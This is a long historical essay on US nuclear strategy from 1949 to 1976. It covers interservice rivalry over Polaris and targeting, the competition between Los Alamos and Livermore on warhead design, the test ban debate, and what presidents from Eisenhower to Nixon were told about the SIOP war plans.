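In January 1961 Lieutenant General David Burchinal, the Air Force's deputy director of plans, gave the service's reply to the Air War College. He said Soviet leaders would find the loss of their nuclear forces the most unacceptable, and he argued that a force that could only punish an attack on the United States was an "open strategic invitation" to attack American allies. The problem was real because a president who answered a Soviet invasion of West Germany by destroying Soviet cities would lose American cities in return, and Soviet leaders might doubt that he would do it. In late 1960 the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group had sharply criticized counterforce, but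 it had also found the threat behind minimum deterrence insufficiently credible.

Supporters of finite deterrence proposed to protect the allies with troops. Johnson's group and Gerard Smith, the State Department's head of policy planning, wanted to expand conventional forces, and Smith expected savings from a smaller nuclear force to pay for the expansion. Eisenhower opposed Smith's changes, and without the additional troops Burchinal's objection remained unanswered. Friedman and colleagues answer it by arguing that Soviet leaders had no wish to fight a major war for Western Europe, so deterring one was never very hard. They cite Soviet war plans that nobody in Washington could read in 1960, but note that some American officials privately held the same view at the time.

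Organizational interest shaped both doctrines. The Navy argued for attacking only cities when its missile could reliably hit only cities. Until 1960 SAC's leaders rejected any limit on a nuclear attack. Friedman and colleagues note that after the Navy had secured control of Polaris, Air Force leaders began to promote a doctrine of striking Soviet forces while sparing cities, a task for which Polaris seemed too inaccurate. SAC had already put Soviet forces first in 1956, so the new element was the sparing of cities.

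Some of Burke's staff thought the Navy could not win. In early 1961 Rear Admiral George Miller proposed moving nuclear forces from the United States to mobile bases at sea. His colleagues agreed with much of his reasoning but feared the other services would call it "parochial". Rear Admiral Thomas Moorer judged the Air Force "too entrenched" to permit such a shift in funding, and advised getting along with the other services.

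### Who would aim the weapons

By 1959 several commands had nuclear weapons and wrote their own plans, so they often aimed at the same targets. Power, SAC's commander, proposed a single strategic command that would also control the Polaris submarines. An unnamed source told the *Washington Star* that the Air Force would have to "walk over a prostrate Arleigh Burke" to get the submarines. Burke argued to McElroy that if one commander controlled everything, his loss could delay retaliation.

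In August 1959 Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed a single target list and a single war plan, both under SAC's commander. Burke replied that the Joint Chiefs should keep control of the plan and decide "how much is enough", because overestimating the effort required would produce a "needlessly high number of weapons".

Kent, then a colonel on the Air Staff, devised the compromise. He advised his superiors to give up their claim to Polaris, because the Navy would never accept it, and to ask instead for a joint planning staff beside SAC's headquarters in Omaha, Nebraska. SAC's commander would head the staff, with a Navy admiral as his deputy. Power agreed reluctantly. Gates, who had succeeded McElroy as secretary of defense, favored the idea, partly because SAC had powerful computers. On August 11, 1960, Burke argued against it before Eisenhower for two hours. Eisenhower, who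 wanted the first strike to be simultaneous and fully integrated, sided with Gates. The new body was the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff.

The next day Burke told the secretary of the Navy that any officer he sent to Omaha would be like a bug encased in plastic. Gates had promised a small target list, but Burke expected a big one and a "tremendous" number of weapons. He also compared the Air Force's methods to those of the Communists. Although he had lost the argument and thought the decision dangerous, Burke sent experienced officers and said he wanted the arrangement to work as well as it possibly could.

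When the staff finished its plan that autumn, the Army and Navy disputed its assumptions about weather, Soviet defenses and the hardness of Soviet factories. Kent got around these objections by proposing that Power present the plan only as the best use of the available weapons, without claiming that it met any requirement. Whether the damage was too little or too much would be a separate question. Before the final meeting, Power invited the Army and Navy representatives to suggest changes to how the weapons were assigned, and he accepted all their suggestions.

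On December 18, 1960, Power told Gates in front of the Joint Chiefs that nobody disputed the plan itself. Gates wanted to approve it that day. When Burke objected that the chiefs had not formally received it, Gates gave them until nine the next morning and warned that he would side with any chief who voted yes. The chiefs approved the plan unanimously.

Power later made sure that Kent became a brigadier general. Kent tells this story with pride nearly fifty years later and believes, probably rightly, that a single plan served the country better than several uncoordinated ones. Nobody gave Gates a false figure, but the gambit removed from the decision the question Burke had been asking for more than a year.

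### The triad as a later explanation

By 1961 the United States had bombers, land-based missiles and missile submarines, a combination later called the triad. The Air Force wanted bombers and then missiles, the Navy wanted its own missile after leaving the Jupiter program, and Eisenhower declined to choose between them. No one had designed the combination, which is why defense officials could not answer Stans. According to Friedman and colleagues, Air Force leaders began using the word "triad" only in the early 1970s, apparently to help justify a new bomber.

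Although the triad was unplanned, its defenders argue that three different forces made a surprise attack much harder. Bombers could take off on warning, missiles in silos were hard to destroy, and submarines were hard to find. An attack timed to catch one force would alert another. Friedman and colleagues concede that the differences between bombers and ICBMs would have complicated a Soviet attack. The argument was stronger in 1960 than it looks today, because Polaris was new and no one could be sure that Soviet scientists would not learn to track submarines. Burke himself had warned his admirals in 1958 not to suggest putting all the "nation's eggs in one basket".

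Later evidence weakened the case. American submarines became quieter with each generation, and after the Cold War the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found them even harder to detect than intelligence agencies had assumed.

The argument also supports having different kinds of forces more than having large ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that an enemy had a one-in-ten chance of disabling each force, and that success against one did not help against the others. The chance of disabling all three would be one in a thousand. That is a good reason to keep three forces, each able to retaliate, but it applies equally if all three are small. SAC also did not act as though survival came first. Its leaders resisted putting bombers in hardened shelters, arguing that larger weapons could destroy the shelters and that the runways would be ruined anyway. They preferred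 to buy more bombers and planned to strike first.

### What rivalry added and what it exposed

Rivalry between the services led to more weapons because the easiest way to end a dispute was to fund both sides' programs. Thor and Jupiter went into production together, as did Polaris and Minuteman. Kennedy soon raised the planned number of Polaris submarines from 19 to 41. The Navy had once offered a fleet of 45 as nearly the whole deterrent, but Kennedy bought the submarines in addition to the Air Force's missiles and bombers.

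The same rivalry produced the best criticism of the buildup. Few people outside the services had the clearances and training to check SAC's work, and the rival services had a strong motive to do so. In October 1960 Navy officers investigated SAC's claim that its computers made it the natural choice to plan targets. According to a Navy memorandum that Burr later published, they concluded that SAC used computers for less than 5 percent of the work. The Army and Navy pressed for limits on ground bursts because fallout would drift over friendly countries, but the Air Force considered the limits unnecessary. Burke warned in December 1960 that the 800 or more Minutemen the Air Force wanted by 1964 would only draw more Soviet missiles onto American soil.

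These critics had interests of their own. Burke attacked fixed bases but defended the nuclear role of his aircraft carriers, which cost a great deal and duplicated some of SAC's work. Not every criticism implied a smaller force, either. The Army and Navy said that SAC overestimated both the hardness of Soviet factories and the number of bombers that would get through Soviet defenses. Correcting the estimate of hardness would have reduced the number of weapons required, but correcting the estimate of bomber losses would have raised it. Criticism from a rival service had little effect unless a president or a secretary of defense acted on it. Eisenhower shared many of Burke's worries about overkill and still gave the planning to SAC.

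In the 1960s the services largely stopped criticizing one another's nuclear weapons. The Kennedy administration began giving each of them a roughly equal and stable share of the budget, so they had less to gain from fighting publicly, and the chiefs learned to present a united position to the Pentagon's civilian leaders. When the Navy's missiles later became accurate enough to destroy many Soviet military targets, weakening the case for ICBMs and bombers, the Navy kept the improvement quiet.

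## Los Alamos and Livermore, 1949–1992

The armed services competed to deliver nuclear weapons, and from 1952 Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design them. A dispute over the hydrogen bomb led to Livermore's founding.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

The Hungarian-born physicist Edward Teller had wanted to build a hydrogen bomb since his wartime work at Los Alamos, but few others in government gave it priority. The military made modest demands even for ordinary atomic bombs, and the physics was very hard. Fitzpatrick (1998), in *Igniting The Light Elements*, traces the delay partly to shortages of computing power and tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that the early design needed.

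The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 gave the hydrogen bomb new supporters. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged his colleagues in a memorandum to pursue it, and he claimed in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) that the memorandum had set off the debate. The commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war. All eight members who attended the meeting that October advised against a crash program.

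The General Advisory Committee (1949) objected on technical grounds that nobody could know whether a hydrogen bomb design worked without exploding one. It still gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years. Once a design worked, engineers could make it almost as powerful as they liked by adding deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. The members expected the bomb to devastate hundreds of square miles, far more than any military target required.

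Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that such a bomb "might become a weapon of genocide" and that the United States should renounce it unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a violator's tests. Both groups argued that if the Soviets built the weapon, American atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. None opposed the nuclear buildup as a whole, and in the same report they asked the commission to study new uranium and plutonium plants and to intensify work on battlefield weapons.

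Teller had argued since 1945 that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, nobody could prevent it. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, lobbied so eagerly that David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, described him and his allies as "drooling at the prospect". The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the secretary of defense that a Soviet monopoly would be "intolerable" and that American restraint would not prevent one. They thought the military case outweighed any moral objection. They also expected hydrogen bombs to replace a larger number of atomic bombs, but the stockpile grew more than a hundredfold between 1949 and 1960.

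Truman sided with the advocates on January 31, 1950, after a meeting of about seven minutes. In a letter to Lilienthal that day, he ordered the commission to determine whether the weapon was feasible and left the scale and pace of the work to the commission and the Pentagon. He had not decided whether to build any. In the public statement that the Nuclear Museum reproduces, he said the commission would continue its work on all atomic weapons, "including the so-called hydrogen or superbomb".

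The committee had been right to doubt the design it examined. In March 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one, which used radiation from a fission bomb to compress the fuel. Oppenheimer called the new approach "technically sweet". In November 1952 Los Alamos exploded a device of about ten megatons. Herbert York, who became Livermore's first director, later concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically right. He thought the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and then caught up, protected in the meantime by its atomic bombs. In 1950, however, Pentagon officials assumed the Soviets might be as far along as the Americans.

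Oppenheimer had given his advice through the proper channel, which is loyal conduct in the sense used here. The commission still withdrew his security clearance in 1954. The board that heard his case found him loyal, but two of its three members counted his conduct over the hydrogen bomb against him. Scientists who later considered opposing a new weapon knew what had happened to him.

### A second laboratory

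Teller thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly and campaigned for a rival laboratory. The Air Force and influential members of Congress backed him. The commission resisted, partly because it doubted that there were enough skilled people for two laboratories.

Livermore's historian, Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, credits the laboratory's creation there partly to a failed accelerator. In 1950 Lawrence had secured an empty naval air station at Livermore for the giant machine, which was supposed to make tritium and plutonium. It never ran without trouble, and new uranium finds in the American West weakened the case for it. But the commission now owned the site, and young Berkeley physicists had used it to prepare measurements for a 1951 test, which went very well. When one of the commissioners approached Lawrence in December 1951, Lawrence could offer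 a laboratory that would cost little and start at once. It opened in September 1952 with 123 employees and York, aged 30, in charge.

Livermore's first designs, tested in 1953 and 1954, yielded so little that observers called them "fizzles". Scientists at Los Alamos were gleeful, according to *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (Bartman 2023), an article for Los Alamos. But even before its designs improved, Livermore had more than a thousand employees, and its budget had doubled in a year to $14 million. Its sponsors wanted a competitor and were willing to wait for results.

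The rivalry between Los Alamos and Livermore probably did little to speed up the hydrogen bomb, although Washington Monthly reports that historians credit it with doing so. Teller and Ulam had their idea eighteen months before Livermore opened, and Los Alamos exploded its device two months after. At most, the threat of a competitor hurried Los Alamos along. In 1954, journalists gave Livermore much of the credit and accused Los Alamos of stalling. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, protested publicly that they were impugning the loyalty of the people who had built every weapon in the stockpile.

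### From military need to design

A new warhead went through numbered phases. In the first, the services and the laboratories discussed a concept. In the second, the Pentagon and the commission jointly studied its feasibility, and either laboratory could propose a design. In the third, the commission assigned one laboratory to develop it. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes formal competitions between Los Alamos and Livermore as routine. Each worked with its own branch of Sandia, a third laboratory that designed the non-nuclear parts.

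The Defense Department set its requirements for a weapon in a document called the military characteristics. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987), written by three Livermore officials, lists these requirements in order of priority. Nuclear safety came first, followed by size and weight, the risk of scattering plutonium, reliability and yield. A designer who could not satisfy all of them was supposed to compromise on the lower ones.

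Sybil Francis studied the competition in her MIT thesis, *Warhead politics* (1995), and in an earlier paper, "Race Horses vs. Work Horses". She attributes the laboratories' different strategies to military demand, congressional support for competition, an informal rule against duplicating each other's work, and Livermore's position as the second laboratory. Because of the rule against duplication, Livermore could not easily win an assignment by offering a slightly better version of a Los Alamos bomb, so it had reason to promise what Los Alamos thought too difficult. Los Alamos, which had designed the existing stockpile, could be more conservative and still have plenty to do.

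Neither laboratory could stay idle for long. Miller and colleagues describe weapon design as a largely empirical skill that senior designers pass on to junior ones through years of testing. A laboratory without assignments would have less to test, and without enough tests its designers' skill would fade. In 1959, during a testing moratorium, Livermore's director, Teller, complained that the lack of tests and the laboratory's commitments to finish weapons for the services were holding back its advanced ideas. *Eternal Hunger* (Zupo 2025), a student paper that applies organization theory to Livermore, argues that the laboratory came to believe that it needed new weapons to survive. Its designers could also sincerely believe that the country's security depended on this work.

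### The Polaris warhead

Livermore made its reputation with a promise Teller gave at a Navy conference at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July 1956, that within five years designers could build a one-megaton warhead light enough to fit in a torpedo. He asked why the Navy wanted to put a 1958 warhead in a missile planned for 1965. In Slate's *A Nuclear Family Rivalry*, Bruce Goodwin, who later headed Livermore's weapons program, said Teller had offered a warhead between a tenth and a twentieth of the size others thought possible.

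Teller had not cleared this with the people who would do the work. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*, Harold Brown, who was responsible for the thermonuclear stage, was "somewhat less than optimistic". Livermore took part enthusiastically in the feasibility study, while Los Alamos sent token representation. Livermore received the assignment in August 1957, and the Pentagon moved the deadline up to 1960 after Sputnik.

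The laboratory met it, though with a warhead of about 600 kilotons. A version of about a megaton followed in 1962, a year later than Teller had promised. Without a light warhead the Navy could not have had its small solid-fuel missile so soon, and Polaris would have been a weaker competitor to Minuteman.

The haste led to a defect in the Polaris warhead. Late in development, designers worried that an accident could set off part of the chemical explosive and cause a nuclear explosion. The United States had stopped testing in 1958, so they could not try out a redesigned core. Instead they put a neutron-absorbing wire inside the existing one, with a small motor to pull it out when the warhead was armed. The wire became brittle in storage and could break, which would make the warhead a dud. In May 1962 a Polaris warhead launched from a submarine exploded as intended over the Pacific, but one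 successful test could not reveal a fault that developed with age. By the mid-1960s engineers feared that three-quarters of the warheads of the higher-yield version would fail, leaving four that worked on a submarine carrying sixteen.

### Small warheads for multiple-warhead missiles

Livermore designed the first two warheads for American MIRVs, missiles whose warheads each go to a separate target. These warheads had to be light because each missile carried several. The W62, with a yield of about 170 kilotons, went on the Air Force's Minuteman III, three to a missile. The W68, of about 40 kilotons, went on the Navy's Poseidon, typically ten to a missile, and the factories built more than 5,000.

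The W68's chemical explosive also deteriorated with age, and around 1980 the factories rebuilt more than half of the warheads with a different explosive. Miller and colleagues report that the yield of a rebuilt W68 fell short of what experienced designers had predicted, and that nobody could explain the shortfall, even in retrospect.

The services and the Pentagon had their own reasons for wanting multiple warheads, so Livermore did not invent the requirement. But Livermore specialized in designing light warheads with large yields, and the officers who wrote the requirement knew what the laboratory could supply.

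### The X-ray laser

In the 1980s Livermore promoted a weapon that no military service had asked for. A nuclear explosion in space would drive intense X-rays into thin metal rods, which would emit laser beams at enemy missiles in the instant before the explosion destroyed the rods. An underground test in November 1980 seemed to show the effect. Teller and his protégé Lowell Wood promoted the idea in Washington, and it attracted a great deal of money after President Ronald Reagan announced his missile defense program in March 1983.

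In December 1983 Edward Teller wrote to Reagan's science adviser that Livermore's X-ray laser was about to enter its engineering phase. Roy Woodruff, who directed the laboratory's weapons program, knew that it was still basic research. He drafted a correction, but Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, would not send it. A year later Teller told senior officials that a single desk-sized device might be able to destroy the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Woodruff drafted another correction, which Batzel also blocked. Meanwhile, Los Alamos physicists warned that contamination in the measuring instruments had probably made the beam look brighter than it was. Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985, and the dispute became public two years later. The program ended in the early 1990s without producing a weapon.

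Teller probably believed his forecasts, as he had at Woods Hole, which makes it difficult to call him disloyal. The failure was also institutional. The official responsible for the work had given a more sober estimate, and the laboratory's director kept it from the people who were relying on Teller's. Spending on beam weapons also limited Livermore's other work. In 1987 Miller, who had taken over Woodruff's position, and his colleagues told Congress that most of the laboratory's increase in test funding had gone to nuclear-driven beam weapons and that it could not sustain both these and weapons physics at a high level.

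### Who created the demand

*Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (2011) reports Francis's view that the rivalry between the laboratories mattered as much as the competition with the Soviet Union. This is a persuasive explanation of the kinds of weapons the United States built. Scientists pushed for the hydrogen bomb before the Joint Chiefs made a formal case for it, Teller raised the Navy's expectations for Polaris, and the X-ray laser began at Livermore.

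The argument is less persuasive for the number of weapons. The laboratories did not choose aim points or set damage goals, and the Joint Chiefs and the commission decided how many warheads the factories would make. Livermore was also barely producing usable designs when the stockpile began its steepest growth. But the laboratories did remove limits on that growth. Light, cheap warheads gave every service something to ask for, and new designs gave the factories a reason to replace old ones.

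### Independent review and safety

"The laboratories need each other to keep each other honest," Teller said of a dispute in the 1970s. Los Alamos physicists played this role when they questioned Livermore's X-ray laser data, which few people elsewhere had the knowledge and clearances to do. Washington Monthly quotes the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who learned about the weaknesses of each laboratory's projects by asking the other. At the end of the Cold War, Livermore reviewers judged the W88, a Los Alamos warhead for submarine missiles, unsafe and advised against building it, but according to the same magazine they were mistaken.

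The National Academies found that the laboratories conducted extensive peer reviews less often and less formally during the testing years than they do today, mainly because each laboratory could check its work with nuclear tests.

The record on safety is mixed. Both laboratories worked on explosives that would not detonate in a crash or fire, but these are heavier for the same energy, and competition to reduce weight discouraged their use. The Navy's W76 and W88 warheads did not use them. In 1972 Sandia developed one of the most important safety improvements, a system to keep a damaged weapon from arming itself, but around 1990 only about half of the stockpile had it.

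### The case against a test ban

In 1978 President Jimmy Carter was negotiating a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests with the Soviet Union and Britain. Batzel and Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, met him that June and argued that the stockpile would become unreliable without tests. Carter retreated from a permanent ban, and Agnew later claimed some of the credit. Bradbury, by then retired, and two other weapons scientists wrote to Carter that inspection and rebuilding could keep existing weapons reliable.

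Nine years later Miller and colleagues set out the laboratories' case in detail. A third of the designs that had entered the stockpile since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems, and in three-quarters of these cases a test had revealed the problem. They argued that nobody could rebuild old weapons exactly, because suppliers closed, materials changed and no specification was ever complete. They thought that experienced designers could manage without tests for a while, but that their judgment might begin to fade in as little as three to five years.

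Supporters of testing conceded that engineers had fixed most problems in the stockpile without a nuclear test, but credited this to judgment the engineers had gained from testing. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist whom members of Congress had asked to study the question, concluded that inspection and careful rebuilding could keep the stockpile reliable. Critics of continued testing blamed many of the faults on inadequate testing before deployment. Both sides could cite the Polaris warhead, because its designers had chosen a wire that proved troublesome during a testing moratorium, when they could not test an alternative.

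The last American test took place on September 23, 1992, and President George H. W. Bush signed a moratorium into law soon afterward. More than thirty years later, the laboratories still assess the stockpile every year without explosive testing and find it reliable. This counts only partly against their warning, because Miller and colleagues had asked for better computers, a fusion research facility and new equipment for non-nuclear experiments, and the government later supplied all of these, partly to win the laboratories' consent to a test ban treaty.

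### The warheads today

After 1992 the laboratories competed less and reviewed each other's work more. In a contest for a new replacement warhead in the 2000s, the government chose Livermore's design. World Politics Review's *Administration Moves Forward With Controversial New Nuclear Warhead* reported that Livermore planned to include the best features of the Los Alamos proposal. Congress declined to fund the warhead.

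Bartman counted seven types of weapon in the stockpile in 2023. Los Alamos is responsible for the B61 bomb, the W78 for land-based missiles, and the W76 and W88 for submarine missiles. Livermore is responsible for the B83 bomb, the W87 for land-based missiles, and the W80 for cruise missiles. Los Alamos designed the W80, but the government transferred it to Livermore after the Cold War, partly to balance the laboratories' workloads.

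New work in 2025 and 2026 follows a similar division. Los Alamos is responsible for the B61-13 bomb and the W93, a future submarine warhead. Livermore is developing the W80-4 for a new air-launched cruise missile and the W87-1 to replace the W78. Bartman expected the W87-1 to enter production in 2030. Once it has replaced the W78, Livermore will be responsible for all American warheads on land-based missiles, and Los Alamos for all those on submarine-launched ballistic missiles.

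## What presidents knew of the war plans, and the launch authority they delegated

SIOP-62, the plan that assigned these warheads to targets, took effect in April 1961. In principle only the president could order it, and most of what he knew about it came from briefings that military staffs wrote.

### The plan on paper

A full preemptive attack under SIOP-62 would have sent 3,240 weapons to 1,060 aim points in the Soviet Union, China and countries allied with them. After a Soviet surprise attack, the United States would have relied on the alert force, the bombers and missiles kept ready for immediate launch. That force alone would have sent 1,706 weapons to 725 aim points, 130 of them in cities and industrial areas.

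An official history that Burr published gives 1,043 aim points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union, while the figure of 1,060 comes from a cable of late April 1961. The history covers the writing of the plan in 1960, and the joint planning staff began revising it within weeks of its taking effect, so the other 17 aim points were probably added later. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the text of a briefing for President Kennedy that September, also gives 1,060.

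| Date | Aim points, whole force | Weapons, whole force | Aim points, alert force | Weapons, alert force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960 (draft) | not given | not given | 654 | 1,459 |
| April 1961 | 1,060 | 3,240 | 725 | 1,706 |
| September 1961 | 1,060 | 3,267 | not given | 1,685 |

The alert force grew over the winter because SAC was preparing to keep half of its bombers on ground alert.

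The figures for explosive yield and deaths have a weaker basis, because they come from notes that Rosenberg and Fred Kaplan, both then doctoral students, took when the Navy opened Admiral Burke's papers in 1981. The archive made copying very difficult, and the Navy soon closed the papers. According to Burr, Kaplan gives 7,847 megatons for the whole force, and the two men put the alert force at between 2,100 and 2,164 megatons. The alert force would have killed an estimated 175 million Russians and Chinese, and the whole force an estimated 285 million, with another 40 million injured. These estimates are probably too low, because the planners left out the effects of fire.

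If the notes are right, the whole force had more than three times the explosive power of the alert force and would have killed about 60 percent more people. Much of the additional power would have fallen on places the alert force would already have destroyed.

### What Eisenhower had asked for

In November 1958 Eisenhower heard the annual report of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small, secret staff that estimated for the National Security Council what a nuclear war would do to each side. That year the subcommittee assumed an American retaliatory attack on military targets and every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people, with 100 megatons for Moscow. It estimated that after thirty days 196 million of the 952 million people in the Soviet bloc and China would be dead.

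Accounts of his reaction differ. Burr's 2004 collection describes him as evidently appalled. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) suggests that he thought the level of destruction was about right but did not want more. He said there was "a human limit" to the devastation people could endure and the United States did not need "100 per cent pulverization". He wanted to know which targets would paralyze the Soviet Union most economically.

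Eisenhower ordered a study, which Lieutenant General Thomas Hickey's staff finished in October 1959. The staff compared attacks on military targets, on cities and industry, and on what it called an optimum mix of the two, and recommended the mix. Kistiakowsky, the White House science adviser, wrote in his diary that this would kill more than a third of the Soviet population and about 100 million Chinese. It would in effect destroy about 100 cities, with at least a megaton used on each.

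The questions put to Eisenhower's study partly determined its answer. The study had to find out both what would deter the Soviet Union and how many targets the United States would have to destroy to "prevail" in a general war. Official policy defined prevailing as surviving as a nation while the enemy lost the will and the ability to fight. That required a much larger force than punishing an attack did. Hickey's staff itself warned that prevailing would become "questionable" once the Soviet Union had long-range missiles.

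On February 12, 1960, Eisenhower discussed the study with a small group of advisers. Kistiakowsky wrote in his diary, the only account that has surfaced, that the president worried a great deal about overkill and that Burke objected to it. Eisenhower nevertheless approved the optimum mix and sent the study to the Joint Chiefs as a basis for planning. In their guidance for SIOP-62, the Chiefs then told the planners to destroy cities to the level the study had indicated.

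That November Eisenhower sent Kistiakowsky to SAC headquarters to examine the resulting plan. Power, who led both SAC and the joint planning staff, cooperated only because the president had signed a letter giving Kistiakowsky nearly the authority of the secretary of defense. Kistiakowsky reported that the plan was the best anyone could expect under the circumstances and that it should take effect. He also thought the damage goals might create "unjustified additional force requirements". He doubted that the other forces needed to follow the alert force in a preemptive attack, because the alert force would do so much damage.

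Eisenhower told his naval aide that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me" and that he wanted to get it "right down to the deterrence". The aide repeated this to Burke by telephone. The Navy's archive has since lost the record of that call, so the quotation depends on Rosenberg, who saw the record in 1981.

Eisenhower still let the plan go forward. Kistiakowsky had recommended it, and rejecting it would have meant returning to separate plans in which several commands aimed at the same places. Eisenhower had also chosen the optimum mix himself, and he had less than two months left in office. He sent Kistiakowsky's report to Gates, who passed it to the Joint Chiefs on January 20, 1961, the day the administration ended.

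### The commanders object

The Joint Chiefs had asked senior commanders for comments, and most replies were critical. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, wrote that comparing the damage goals with what one small bomb did to Hiroshima showed "the extremes to which we have gone". He worried that fallout from about 3,400 weapons would endanger Americans and their allies. Vice Admiral Fitzhugh Lee, the acting Atlantic commander, wrote that the full force would do more damage than the Joint Chiefs' own guidance required. He wanted them to define an essential task for the forces if deterrence failed, and to be able to stop part of an attack himself.

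General David Shoup, the Marine Corps commandant, objected to how the plan treated China. According to Kaplan, whose account draws on interviews, Shoup asked Power what would happen if China were not in the war, and Power said he hoped nobody would think of that, "because it would really screw up the plan". Shoup replied that a plan that killed millions of Chinese "when it isn't even their war is not a good plan". In February 1961 he put his objection in writing, in more formal terms. A policy that Eisenhower had approved in 1959 allowed attacks on China and the other communist countries "as necessary", but SIOP-62 put all of them on a single target list.

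Power conceded little. In February 1961 he told the Joint Chiefs that their existing guidance was good enough for the next plan. In June he assured them that his staff had improved its methods. The Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) records that the Atlantic and Pacific commands' representatives on that staff disagreed, complaining that the methods were for all practical purposes the same. In July, Power proposed to start work under the old instructions if new ones did not arrive by August.

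Power's position was defensible. Kistiakowsky himself thought SIOP-62 was faithful to its directives, and the officers responsible for operating the forces doubted that they could yet carry out anything more selective. Many of the missiles and bombers might not survive if they waited. But Power would have acted in much the same way whether he defended his instructions because they suited his command or because he thought them sound, and both may have been true.

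### Kennedy's briefings

Kennedy heard his first Net Evaluation briefing on July 20, 1961, during the crisis over Berlin. It described a Soviet surprise attack in 1963 that would kill between 48 and 71 million Americans outright. A month after the American retaliation, 67 million people in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China would be dead. Kennedy said to Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, "And we call ourselves the human race," probably after this briefing.

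That September General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, briefed him on SIOP-62. The planners had reduced more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729 installations, which the 1,060 aim points covered. The plan's 14 options differed only in how much time the forces had to prepare. Essentially only the alert force would launch with 15 minutes' warning, and the entire force would launch with 14 hours or more.

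The briefing told Kennedy that he could spare the Soviet Union's European allies, apart from their air defenses, and that he could order the forces not to attack cities directly. It advised him against doing either. The plan was "designed for execution as a whole", and the staff could not quickly rework it after an order to attack. About 800 of the aim points were military, many of them near cities, so fallout would still kill millions of people and the Soviets might not notice the restraint.

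These were serious arguments, and the one about fallout was probably right. But the planners had created some of the difficulty themselves. They had timed each wave of bombers to use the gaps that earlier weapons would open in Soviet defenses, so leaving out one part of the attack endangered the rest. Lemnitzer also told Kennedy that some Soviet weapons would probably reach the United States even after an American first strike.

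### SIOP-63

McNamara and his deputies wanted alternatives to an all-out attack. In May 1961 they sent the commanders a memorandum, drafted by the Pentagon analyst Daniel Ellsberg, that called for options to hold back reserves, avoid cities and leave out whole countries. The Joint Chiefs' new guidance, which reached the planning staff that October, divided the targets into nuclear forces, other military forces, and cities and the military targets inside them. It combined these groups into five options.

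| Option | When the president would use it | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before an expected Soviet attack | Nuclear forces |
| 2 | Before an expected Soviet attack | Nuclear and other military forces |
| 3 | On warning that an attack was under way | Nuclear forces |
| 4 | On warning that an attack was under way | Nuclear and other military forces |
| 5 | On warning that an attack was under way | All of these, and cities |

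SIOP-63 took effect in August 1962. It kept the goal of a 90 percent chance of severe damage to bomber bases, missile sites and other nuclear targets. It also reserved enough weapons to do significant damage to 70 percent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities. Raymond Garthoff, a former State Department official, recalled in his memoirs that the planners assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow.

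The forces in the more flexible plan carried 3,419 weapons in August 1962, slightly more than SIOP-62 had used the year before, and the planners expected 3,711 by December. One insider later called the plan "five choices for massive retaliation". Where the options conflicted, the staff had instructions to favor the fifth, which attacked everything. The third had the lowest priority, and Lemnitzer doubted that anyone would ever use it.

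SAC's historians calculated that a president could choose among as many as 4,000 courses of action by combining the options with orders to spare particular countries. They added that an attack would probably wreck the communications he would need to make that choice. Vice Admiral Edward Parker, Power's first deputy on the planning staff, preferred to trust the commanders in the field to do their best with what they had.

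Kennedy received a briefing on SIOP-63 on September 14, 1962, a month before the Cuban missile crisis, but nobody has found the text. A year later, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee told him that neither country could avoid very severe damage in a full nuclear war, even if the United States struck first. Kennedy concluded that the two sides had reached a stalemate and that preemption no longer offered an advantage, but the option to preempt stayed in the plan.

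### Seven years for a smaller option

Richard Nixon received his first briefing on the war plan on January 27, 1969, a week after taking office. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) reports that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, were startled because the options seemed too destructive to use or even to threaten. In 1971 the smallest option still used about 3,200 weapons. The Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169, which reviewed nuclear policy in 1973, put the smallest option in recent revisions of the plan at 2,500 warheads.

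Kissinger began asking for smaller nuclear strike options in 1969. The Joint Chiefs replied that the war plan was fine and that changes would weaken it. Kissinger wrote "What does this mean?" on the covering memorandum. Another study found that none of the main command centers could both survive an attack and run a limited nuclear war. Kissinger raised the subject again in July 1970, but Nixon showed little enthusiasm for a new study.

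Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, appointed a panel in early 1972, and its work led to a directive that Nixon signed in January 1974. The new plan, SIOP-5, took effect in early 1976, seven years after Nixon's briefing and after he had resigned.

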